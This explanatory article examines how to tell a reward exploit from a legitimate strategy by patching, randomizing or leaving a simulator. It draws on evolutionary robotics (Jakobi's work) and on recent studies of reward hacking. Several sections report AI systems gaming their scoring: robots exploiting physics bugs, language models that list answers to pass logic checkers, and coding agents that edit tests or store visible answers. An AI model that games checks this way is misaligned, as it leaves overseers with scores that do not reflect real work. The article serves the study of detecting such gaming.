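# Testing whether an AI solution is an exploit by patching, randomizing or leaving its simulator

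## The question, the terms and the logic of the test

Engineers often train AI systems in a simulator, a computer program that imitates the physical world or another setting where the system will later work. Training in a simulator is fast and doesn't break hardware. But a system sometimes finds an exploit, which is a solution that scores well by means its designers did not intend and would reject, such as taking advantage of an error in the simulated physics. A legitimate strategy achieves what the designers wanted by acceptable means, though it may look just as strange as an exploit.

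One proposed way to tell whether a solution is an exploit is to change the environment and see whether the solution still works. Designers can repair the flaw they suspect, run the system in many randomly altered copies of the simulator, move it to a different simulator, or put it on a real robot. The same idea appears in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong. It lists what a defensible report of reward hacking (a common name for exploiting a flawed score) should state, including whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole.

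### An invented walker

Suppose a team wants a two-legged robot that walks fast, and builds a simulated copy of it on a simulated floor. A policy, the rule for choosing the robot's actions, receives the joint angles many times a second and sends a command to each motor. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the robot falls over at first. Reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, then adjusts them to raise a score called the reward. The team has no formula for "walks well", so it gives one point per metre of forward travel. This score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the team wants.

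The simulator moves time forward in small steps, so a foot that comes down fast can be above the floor at one step and two centimetres inside it at the next. The program then pushes the foot out, and an error in the contact code makes this push add energy that nothing in the scene supplied. If the foot lands at the right angle, part of the push points forward. Training can produce this behaviour without any information about the error, because policies that stamp travel farther and so receive more reward. The trained walker skids at 4 metres a second, while the best ordinary gait in the same simulator reaches 1.5.

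The walker is made up, but similar errors have occurred in real simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes soft robots evolved in simulation. To save computation, the simulator took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells. The lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that corrected this made the robots vibrate and drift across the floor. The researchers patched the system by increasing damping at ground contact, raising the minimum body size and changing how the program set its time step.

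Contact errors still occur. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, traced one in PhysX, a physics engine that several current robot benchmarks use. The engine reported an overlap of about two centimetres between an object and the thin wall of its container, although the two were not touching, and removed the whole overlap in a single step. In one episode, a can a robot had just placed in a basket sped up from 0.2 to 22 metres a second. The error mostly hurt the policies, which had done the task but got no credit.

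### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

The walker's stamping fits the definition of specification gaming given by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind. They define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward, so a bug in the physics is also a mistake in the specification.

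*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, separates those two parts by distinguishing a flawed reward from a flawed environment. Its standard case of a flawed reward is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which the trained agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game worked correctly, but its points did not track winning. Hide-and-seek agents that learned to surf on boxes are a case of a flawed environment. The invented walker is another, because forward travel is a reasonable thing to reward and the fault was in the contact code. The usual repair is a new scoring rule for a flawed reward and a bug fix or an explicit constraint for a flawed environment.

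Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between flawed environments and flawed rewards fuzzy, as one of their cases shows. Agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II ran out of the zone in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well on their behalf. The case is classed as a flawed environment because the developers changed the zone's boundary logic. It would have been classed as a flawed reward if they had penalized the agents for leaving the zone instead.

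Making a simulator's physics more realistic is a sensible check on flaws in the physics, but a poor one on flaws in the score. Once the contact code is corrected, stamping no longer helps the walker. In CoastRunners, circling would still earn points if the water were thicker, or even if the lagoon were built full size with a real boat, because the scoring rule would be the same. Changing the layout might do more, since Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon.

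### Two claims and four outcomes

The proposal contains two claims, and one can be true while the other is false. The collapse claim is that exploits stop working when the environment changes. The survival claim is that legitimate strategies keep working.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, make both claims about language models, in a setting simple enough to make them nearly exact. A model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the answers, such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". A checker that tests only whether the labels are correct accepts the list. The researchers then renamed every train and car, kept the colours and other attributes the same, and checked the same answer again. The rule still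 held, but the list failed. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which had trained against automatic checkers, produced such lists, while the older GPT-4 models produced none.

Renaming works this well because it preserves every relation among the trains, so a rule about those relations must logically survive it. No change to a floor or a motor comes with a proof that every good gait will still work, so for a walker this is an empirical claim that could be wrong. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) accordingly checks two claims separately when it repairs automatic graders for coding tasks. The repair must block the known exploit, and a different AI agent must confirm that an honest solution still passes.

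With two kinds of strategy and two possible results, there are four outcomes.

| | Still works after the change | Stops working after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate strategy | Rightly accepted | Wrongly rejected (a fragile good strategy) |
| Exploit | Wrongly accepted (a persistent exploit) | Rightly rejected |

Testers have to decide what "still works" means, including how much speed the walker may lose before it counts as having failed. They also have to choose between a frozen-policy test, which runs the trained policy in the changed environment with no further learning, and a retraining test, which trains again there and checks whether the same kind of strategy comes back. The two tests can give different results. A small change to the time step might disrupt the walker's stamping, and a day of further training might restore it with new timing.

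The perturbation family is the set of changed environments in which a strategy has to keep working. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that in robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate uncertainty, no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size. Saying that a strategy survived the test therefore means little until someone names the changes.

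### Dependence is a fact, acceptability is a judgement

Suppose the team corrects the contact code and the walker, which had moved at 4 metres a second, now barely moves. If nothing else changed, the team has learned that the speed depended on the error. A careful experiment can establish this kind of causal dependence. Zhou and colleagues did so for the thrown objects by replaying recorded episodes bit for bit with one setting changed, a cap on how fast the engine may push overlapping bodies apart. On the can-and-basket task, one policy had failed 23 of 90 episodes, and 21 of those failures involved an ejection. Under the cap, 18 of the failures became successes.

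Whether the dependence is acceptable is a separate question. Every legitimate gait would also fail if the floor had no friction, but nobody would call walking an exploit of friction. The team objects to the contact error because the robot is meant for real floors, which do not have it. In the terms of Nick Jakobi, a researcher in evolutionary robotics, friction is a base set aspect of the simulator and the error is an implementation aspect. An animator who only wanted a character to cross the screen quickly might keep the skidding walker, even though it depends on the same error.

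Krakovna and colleagues write that a discovered loophole is a good sign for someone comparing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve the stated objective, but a problem for someone who needs the intended result. They contrast two surprising solutions. In the first, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it earned that reward by flipping the block over. The second is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which Go experts did not expect but came to admire. They place both on a single spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

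Intent also appears in the formal definitions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) compares the proxy with a "true" reward function, and calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy trained on the proxy as hacking if it earns less true reward than an ordinary reference policy, such as typical human driving. The last two definitions are precise once the true reward is specified. The walker's team does not have a true reward function, which is a large part of why changing the environment is appealing.

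The means can also matter independently of the result. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents problems with defective automatic checkers and counted any edit to the test files as reward hacking, even when the submitted program was correct. A correct program would also pass a repaired checker, so it would survive the change of environment even though the run was a hack by that definition. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines hacking separately for each kind of task, on the grounds that reasonable people can disagree about particular strategies.

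### How far a result should move the odds

Since either kind of strategy can pass or fail, a result is evidence of some strength, and Bayes' rule gives the strength. Write the odds of legitimacy as the probability that a strategy is legitimate divided by the probability that it is an exploit. If the strategy survives the change, then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(survives | legitimate) / P(survives | exploit)

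The prior odds are the odds before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Doctors interpret diagnostic tests the same way. *Likelihood ratios*, an article on clinical practice, defines the ratio as the chance of a result in a patient with the disease divided by the chance of that result in a person without the disease.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of legitimate strategies survive a certain change and 20% of exploits do. Survival then multiplies the odds that a strategy is legitimate by 80/20, or 4. Failure divides those odds by 4, because 20% of legitimate strategies fail and 80% of exploits do. A team that starts at even odds ends at an 80% chance of legitimacy after a pass and 20% after a failure. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. A walker moving at nearly three times the best ordinary speed might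 start at only 10%, and a pass would raise that to about 31%. An ordinary-looking gait that started at 90% would still be at about 69% after a failure.

The symmetry comes from the choice of 80 and 20. In the worked case in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 10.3 and a negative one multiplies them by 0.3, so the positive result is much stronger evidence. The environment test can also be asymmetric, because fragile good strategies lower P(survives | legitimate) and persistent exploits raise P(survives | exploit).

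| Invented case | Legitimate strategies that survive | Exploits that survive | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Many fragile good strategies | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Many persistent exploits | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Both | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Fragility mainly weakens a failure as evidence of an exploit, while persistence mainly weakens a pass as evidence against one. In the last row, a strategy that passes is slightly more likely to be an exploit than it was before the test.

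The change itself can make good strategies fail. When Zhou and colleagues left their speed cap on for entirely new episodes, one policy's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 87.5% to 50%, which suggests that the cap disrupted something the placement needed. With a narrower fix for the same bug, which repaired the faulty threshold that produced the false overlaps, the same policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. An exploit can also persist if every altered simulator in the family runs the same contact code, because the invented walker's stamping would then work in all of them.

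A failure that is expected but not observed does not change the odds that a solution is an exploit. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a robotic fish in a simulator whose thrust depends only on how fast the tail moves, so a small, rapid flutter can produce as much thrust as a broad, slow stroke. A policy with direct control of the motor learned the flutter. The researchers expected that gait not to work in water and built a controller that could not produce it. They never ran the flutter on the real fish, and they write that they cannot assess the gait, which does not mean it is wrong.

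Likelihood ratios from repeated passes can be multiplied only when the results are independent, given the kind of strategy. If each pass multiplies a walker's odds by 4, five independent passes multiply them by 1,024. But if the walker passes at five slightly different friction settings and its stamping does not depend on friction, the first pass makes the other four almost certain, so together they add almost nothing.

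## Jakobi's account of why some controllers survive the move to a real robot

The terms "base set aspect" and "implementation aspect" come from Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), an early and unusually exact statement of the idea behind changing the environment. Jakobi worked at the University of Sussex on robots with evolved controllers. "Controller" is an older word for a policy, which here is a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population of random controllers, scores each on a task, and replaces the worse ones with mutated and recombined copies of the better ones. The score, called fitness, serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning.

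Evolving a controller takes thousands of scored trials, and a physical robot can run them only in real time. One experiment Jakobi cites took 65 hours to evolve a controller that drove a small wheeled robot around without hitting anything. Simulators run faster, but critics had argued that for complicated robots and behaviours, a simulator accurate enough to trust would be too slow to run or too hard to build. Jakobi replied that a simulator can be crude as long as no controller can reliably score well by depending on the crude parts.

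The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical system it represents. Jakobi counts a controller as having crossed it if the real robot reliably does the task. The robot's movements don't have to match the simulated ones, so a gait that is jerkier on hardware still passes.

### What a controller may depend on

Jakobi starts from two shortcomings that every simulator has. It leaves most of the world out, and it models the rest inaccurately.

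The designer deals with the omissions by picking a base set, a list of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task. The list might include how the wheels respond to motor commands and how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. The parts of the program that model these interactions are its base set aspects. But the program has to return some value in every situation, including those the designer never modelled, so arbitrary numbers and processes fill the gaps. These implementation aspects have no basis in reality, but a controller can come to depend on them.

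A controller is *base set exclusive* if its behaviour depends only on the simulator's base set aspects. If those aspects were perfectly accurate, such a controller would have to work on the real robot, because everything that affects its behaviour would be the same there. Jakobi writes that a controller depending on an implementation aspect will "more likely than not" fail. It might still work, because an arbitrary value in the simulator can happen to match the real world.

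A controller must also be *base set robust*, meaning that it still does the task despite inaccuracies in how the simulator models the real interactions. Controllers that use feedback to correct themselves tend to have this property. How much robustness a controller needs depends on the task, and Jakobi notes that even a crude strategy with no correction works if the target is large enough. In Jakobi's account, a controller that is both base set exclusive and base set robust will transfer successfully.

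The distinction helps interpret a failed test. The invented walker's stamping depends on a contact error, so it is not base set exclusive. A gait that exploits no error but is tuned to one exact value of friction would be base set exclusive but not base set robust, and it might also fall over on a real floor. A team that only watches the robot fall cannot tell these cases apart. It would learn more by changing the contact code alone and then the friction alone, because only a failure under the change of contact code points to an exploit. The team can interpret these tests this way only if it has already decided what belongs in the base set, and therefore what it wants the robot to rely on.

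### Three steps for building the simulator

Jakobi turns the two properties into a method:

1. Choose a base set sufficient for the behaviour, and build a simulator that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, by enough that no controller can in practice score well reliably while depending on one.
3. Vary every base set aspect at random from trial to trial as well. The variation should be wide enough to cover the simulator's likely errors, but narrow enough that good controllers can still evolve.

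The "radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis" in the title is that controllers that score reliably in such a simulator will transfer to reality, no matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is. Modern domain randomization is based on much the same idea.

Jakobi illustrates an implementation aspect with a sensor that returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. If the designer knows only this range, the range is the base set aspect, but the program still has to produce a particular number. If it returned 7 every time, a controller might evolve that responds only to exactly 7.

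Drawing a new random number at every reading would still leave something for a controller to depend on. In every trial, the readings would flicker and, if the draws were uniform, their average over many readings would be close to 6.5. The real sensor may not behave in either way. Jakobi therefore varies how the values are generated from trial to trial. The sensor might return a steady 7 in one trial, a steady 2 in the next and a flickering signal in another. These trials share only the range from 0 to 13, which is the fact the designer meant the controller to use.

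This creates selection pressure because each fitness score averages several trials, so a controller that does well in all of them should outscore one that does well in a few. It may not if an exploit scores much higher than legitimate behaviour in the trials where it works. The invented walker covers 4 metres a second by stamping and 1.5 with the best ordinary gait. If the contact error is present in half the trials and stamping gets nowhere in the others, stamping still averages 2 metres a second and outscores the ordinary gait. The error would have to be absent from more than 62.5% of trials for the ordinary gait to score higher. Jakobi's later version of the method, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, adds a requirement that only controllers that do the task reliably can get the maximum score. The walker's team could meet this requirement by capping the speed that counts towards the score.

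### The 1995 experiment and the exploited noise

Jakobi's insistence on variation between trials came from an earlier experiment. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a cylindrical two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured the real robot's sensors and motors and fitted their equations to the data, which made their simulator more detailed than the crude ones Jakobi later recommended.

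They set two tasks. One was to cover as much ground as possible in a square arena with four cylinders in it, without collisions. The fitness was

F = V(1 − √D)

where V is the total wheel speed and D measures how far turns in one direction outweigh turns in the other. The second task was to drive towards a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena. For each task the researchers ran evolution five times with no noise in the simulator, five times with noise at the level they had measured on the real robot, and five times with double that spread. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the robot and marked, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

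| Average match (range over five controllers) | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 6.2 (4–8) | 8 (7–9) | 6.8 (5–8) |
| Light seeking | 5.6 (4–8) | 7.8 (6–10) | 5.4 (2–7) |

Realistic noise gave the best average match on both tasks, but the evidence is thin because there were only five controllers in each condition, the ranges overlap, and the marks were the three researchers' subjective judgements. The individual failures are more informative because Jakobi and colleagues worked out how they happened.

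One obstacle avoider evolved in a simulator without noise, where identical situations always produced identical movements. The controller scored well by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which took it around the room indefinitely. The real robot never responded in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were always slightly off and it could not settle into the circuit. The network also did not respond to obstacles on one side. This defect had mattered little on its perfect path in the simulator, but the real robot ended up hitting things.

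The other failure was a light-seeking controller that evolved in simulation with twice the real robot's noise. It used two sensors, one on each side, and each drove the wheel on the opposite side. This is a well-known and sound design: when the light is off to the left, the left sensor speeds up the right wheel and the robot turns left. But in this controller, both sensors were barely lit when the robot faced the lamp directly. The network sorted its inputs into bands, and at that angle the two readings were too low to leave the lowest band at the same time. The simulated robot still moved forward because the exaggerated noise occasionally pushed both readings up together and drove both wheels. This rarely happened at the real noise level, so the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall. The controller scored 7 out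 of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it.

So a perturbation can itself be exploited. The researchers had added noise beyond the real level partly to see whether it would blur the simulator's defects, but called their support for that idea inconclusive. Jakobi later concluded that because the double noise was present in every trial, it had become one more feature of the simulator that controllers could rely on but that had no basis in reality. He kept realistic noise within each trial and recommended changing its level between trials.

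The problem mainly affects the retraining test. If a team adds random pushes to the walker's floor and retrains, the new policy may come to need the pushes. A frozen policy that has never trained with them has had no chance to adapt to them.

The 1995 work is still a standard reference. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), which evolves controllers for small wheeled robots called e-pucks, cites it to support the claim that validation and suitable noise reduce the reality gap. For the 2026 study, researchers rebuilt the e-puck in a physics simulator and checked each component before using it.

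### A T-maze built from two corridors

Jakobi tested the full method in 1997 with two deliberately minimal simulators. The first was again for the Khepera. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on one side, and at a T-junction has to turn towards the side where the light was. The controller must therefore store which side the light was on until the robot reaches the junction.

The simulator modelled only an endless straight corridor, not a T-maze, using about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. After the simulated robot had travelled a set distance, the program rotated it by ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. The robot then had a wall in front of it and open space on both sides, as at a real junction. The infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so for most of the route they give the same readings in a maze as in an endless corridor.

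The simulator had solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze has the mouth of the first corridor. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that wall as an implementation aspect, setting them to maximum in some trials, low in others and random in others. The program also drew new corridor widths (13 to 23 centimetres), corridor lengths, starting angles and light positions for each trial. It varied the base set by changing the sensors' response and adding an offset to the wheel speeds, which made the robot curve when it should have gone straight.

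Jakobi lists the corridor's width among the implementation aspects. Real corridors have widths, but the particular width a designer types in has no counterpart in reality. In practice, the category covers whatever the designer doesn't want the behaviour to depend on.

Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, whereas the same trials on a robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi loaded one typical network onto a real Khepera and ran it 60 times, 20 in each of three corridor widths, with the light on the left in half the trials. It turned the correct way in all 60. The narrowest corridor was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

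### Triangles, squares and disco lights

The second robot, the Sussex gantry robot, hung from a moving frame and behaved like a small wheeled vehicle with a camera. It had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square on the wall of a black arena. Colleagues had already evolved controllers for this task on the real robot in about 36 hours. These were about 80% reliable under constrained lighting and failed if someone opened the blinds. They failed completely after researchers at the laboratory strung up the "disco lights", lamps that flashed at different frequencies.

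Under those lights, Jakobi could predict only roughly how bright any one point in the camera image would be. On a scale from 0 to 15, a point on the black wall nearly always gave between 0 and 13, and a point on a white shape gave 14 or 15. The base set consisted of those two ranges and the way the robot moved. For each trial, the program chose one of three ways to set values within the ranges: values that changed over time, values that changed as the robot turned, or one constant value per range. Points on the floor and ceiling could take any value from 0 to 15, which made them useless to a controller. To cover errors in the base set, the program also tilted the simulated camera, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 centimetres and changed the robot's momentum.

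The evolved network turned the robot in a tight circle until the triangle came into view and then steered towards it. Under the full disco lights, the real robot succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One failure happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the lights. In another, the robot drove into a wall for no clear reason. In the other three, the robot started from the farthest position, missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

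These are strong results for such simple simulators, and they support the claim that a simulator doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. But they don't isolate what the variation contributed. Jakobi reports real-world trials of one network per task, and he doesn't compare either network with one evolved in the same simulator without the variation. He writes that the gantry controllers did significantly better than any evolved by other methods, but he had also changed the type of network. The type his colleagues had used repeatedly failed to evolve reliable behaviour in the varied simulator.

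Jakobi's next robot had eight legs and sixteen motors, and he relied on the scoring, rather than random variation between trials, to make its controllers transfer. The simulator's physics was plainly wrong, since even a leg in the air helped to move the body, though it helped less the higher it was. To go fast in this simulator, a controller had to lift the legs that were swinging the wrong way as high as possible and plant the others firmly, which is also how to walk on a real floor. Penalties for instability and for dragging the belly ruled out most of the situations that the simulator got wrong. Jakobi reports that the controllers worked on the real robot, but he gives no measurements. If he is right, a controller can respond to a false feature of its simulator and still transfer, as long as the feature favours the same behaviour as reality does. He adds that the approach may be no use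 for many robots, because designers may not know in advance what successful behaviour involves.

### What the designer has to know in advance

Jakobi says that the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable is identifying them. Some are shortcuts that the designer put in on purpose, like the missing junction in the T-maze. Most are accidental by-products of writing the program, which he describes as subtle and hard to spot. The walker's contact error is one of these, and a team that doesn't know about it won't vary it. A designer also can't easily be sure that the varied versions of an aspect have nothing in common. Jakobi argues that, with enough variation, controllers that use the aspect are likely to be much harder to evolve than controllers that do without it.

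Twenty years later, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, still described simulated robots that commonly "explode", breaking their own joints because this throws the main body forward at high speed. None of the simulators they had tried removed the reality gap. Their preferred remedy does not require a list of implementation aspects. A learning algorithm uses around 20 trials on the real robot to predict which behaviours the simulator reproduces accurately, and evolution then favours behaviours that both perform well in simulation and are predicted to be accurate. On a four-legged robot, the fitness of high-scoring gaits chosen this way differed by less than 10% between simulation and reality, compared with more than 100% for the gaits with the best simulated scores.

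Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, tried to do without the list by putting the noise into the controller. Each time the program built a network for a trial, it slightly altered the evolved weights at random. When friction became unpredictable, simulated four-legged robots evolved this way climbed over walls about as well as before, while robots evolved without the noise got worse. Stanton calls this test preliminary, and it involved no physical robot. It also bears on robustness more than on exploits, because this kind of noise would not eliminate the walker's stamping if the stamping still worked with slightly different weights.

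Designers must also judge how much variation to use. For base set aspects, Jakobi suggests relying on the designer's rough idea of how inaccurate the simulator is, and he warns that reliable controllers will not evolve at all if there is too much variation. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, found such a limit. A simulated humanoid failed to learn to walk when its starting joint angles varied with a spread of 0.1 radians, but learned in most runs when the spread was 0.03. It tolerated less variation than simpler robots did, so no single amount would suit every task. Carvalho and Nolfi write that experimenters still choose the range by intuition.

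Jakobi also admits that a minimal simulator limits the cues a controller can use. Evolution on a real robot can build a reliable behaviour on any feature of the surroundings, including features the designer never thought of, but in a minimal simulator it can rely only on the base set. He sees some benefit in this limit because it excludes accidental cues, like the time of day in a well-known story about a network trained to recognize tanks, but it also excludes useful ones. In a real T-maze, the mouth of the first corridor is directly behind the robot when it has to choose a direction, and a controller could sensibly use that opening to detect that it has reached the junction. Jakobi had randomized the readings from that opening, so a controller that depended on them would have scored badly in his simulator even though it might have worked well in the real maze.

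## Repairing the flaw and testing again

When a team has already found a flaw, the most direct form of the test is to patch it and check whether the strategy still works. A patch is a deliberate repair of one identified flaw in the environment or its scoring. The team can test the policy unchanged (a frozen-policy test) or after further training (a retraining test).

### When the two versions disagree

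Suppose the walker's team has a second policy, which moves at 1.5 metres a second with an ordinary gait. The team corrects the contact code, which also makes the simulated floor stop each foot a few milliseconds earlier. The ordinary policy learned its timing on the old floor, so it trips and covers almost no ground. The stamping policy also stops, so the frozen-policy test gives the same result for both.

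The team then trains each policy for another hour. The ordinary gait returns to 1.5 metres a second within minutes, with slightly different timing. The stamping policy never gets back to 4 metres a second, and by the end of the hour it has begun to walk like the ordinary one. The ordinary gait was fragile, because repairing the error disrupted it, but it did not depend on the error.

Retraining makes the result harder to interpret, because it shows what the learning algorithm finds in the repaired environment, which may not be what the first policy was doing. If the retrained walker reached 4 metres a second again, the team would have to watch it move to learn whether the patch had left part of the contact error in place or training had found a second error.

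If a patch changes only the score, a policy that does not receive the reward as an input will act exactly as it did before, so the team can rescore its old recordings. For example, if CoastRunners stopped awarding points for targets that reappear, the circling boat would predictably keep circling and score lower, so no experiment is needed. Rescoring is more useful when testers cannot tell by looking which solutions depend on the flaw.

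### Patch histories in two games

The simulator in which hide-and-seek agents surfed on boxes had already been repaired once. According to Dharna and colleagues, Baker and colleagues trained a team of hiders against a team of seekers in the physics engine MuJoCo, with walls, blocks and ramps that the agents could move. In the first builds, the ground had no edge, so the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They always won. The researchers then put walls around the play area and added a penalty for going outside it.

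That ended the running away. In later training, the hiders learned to block entrances with boxes and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls, the kind of invention the researchers had hoped for. Then the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and surf it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The wall was presumably one of those added in the first repair, in which case that repair made the new exploit possible. Dharna and colleagues report no patch for either later exploit.

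The second history comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which a separate policy controls each unit of a small army. Its designers rewarded agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. But the Protoss, one of the game's races, have units whose shields regrow. The agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them down again for more reward. Dharna and colleagues write that after a patch for this, the agents found the escape described earlier, in which they left their zone of control and the game's built-in AI fought for them.

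The order of these two exploits is uncertain. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, places the escape in "the first experiments", which ran without reward shaping, meaning without extra points for intermediate progress such as damage. Agents in those runs had no reason to farm shields, so the escape may not have followed the patch, unless the patch was to remove the points for damage. Foerster also recalls that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan until the team looked at what the agents were doing.

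In these two games, a different exploit turned up after a repair, but sometimes the old behaviour returns. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on office tasks, with another language model helping to grade the results. The agent operated other software through commands known as tool calls, and the grading hardly punished malformed ones. At training step 93, one attempt earned full reward even though the software had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 attempts at these tasks contained rejected calls.

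The researchers restarted from the model saved at step 70 and deducted 0.1 points for each format error, but the problem returned by step 146. They then restarted from step 130 with shorter attempts, and it returned by step 187. On the third try, they restarted from step 170 and ended each attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call. Training stayed stable through step 270. The malformed calls were closer to sloppiness that the grading tolerated than to a clever exploit, but the first two tries show how a problem can return during retraining when a repair fails. Retraining from a saved copy also has a weakness, because each copy had already trained under weak grading and may have kept the habit. Starting from scratch would test a repair more cleanly but require much more training.

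### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

Rescoring is informative for the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues. The model writes one answer, and the researchers score it with two checkers, so this is a pure frozen test. They call the method Isomorphic Perturbation Testing.

A task T has three parts: background facts B, the positive examples E⁺ (eastbound trains) and the negative examples E⁻ (westbound trains). The model proposes a hypothesis H. The hypothesis is complete if B and H together imply that every train in E⁺ is eastbound, and consistent if they don't imply it of any train in E⁻. The researchers then apply a one-to-one renaming, Φ, to the trains and cars but leave attributes such as "red" alone, which gives a new task T^Φ. By their definition,

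H is a shortcut if it is complete and consistent on T but not on T^Φ.

Their example has only two trains.

| | Original task | Renamed task |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has car0, which is red; train1 has car1, which is blue | t1 has c1, which is red; t2 has c2, which is blue |
| Correct labels | train0 east, train1 west | t1 east, t2 west |
| "A train with a red car is eastbound" | Passes | Passes |
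| "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" | Passes | Fails, because nothing in it implies that t1 is eastbound |

Some shortcuts were harder to spot. On one problem, GPT-5 wrote a list of individual cars in the form of a general rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has this car, or that car, and so on. A person skimming the output might accept the rule, but it fails after renaming because it still identifies the cars by name.

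Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the paper's table). Higher effort also raised its rate of genuine solutions on the hardest quarter of the puzzles from 8% to 44%. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. One small model, GPT-5 Nano, accounts for 368 of them, but GPT-5-mini at high effort shows the same pattern, with 1 shortcut in levels 1 to 10 and 82 in levels 11 to 20.

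Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training against automatic checkers, but their comparison between models supports this only loosely. They have to assume how OpenAI trained its models. All three OLMo-3 models in the study were trained against such checkers, yet two produced no shortcuts. The third, which was trained this way for longer, produced 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker that gave the reward. The first copy was rewarded on the original names and the second on the renamed task. The first copy's scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original names kept climbing while its score on the renamed task levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. Training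 the second copy amounts to a retraining test of the repaired checker, and its gap stayed near zero, so the shortcut did not come back.

But the experiment could detect only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could describe the colour and length of every car in each eastbound train, in enough detail that the description fitted no other train in the puzzle. A list of these descriptions would be no more of a general rule than a list of names, but it would still work however the names were changed.

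### What held-out tests caught and missed

Programming tasks allow a looser version of the same check, in which the tester runs the finished program on tests the agent never saw. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tried this on three commercial coding agents from 2025: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent attempted 154 hard competition problems and could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. A program that had merely stored the visible answers should fail these hidden tests.

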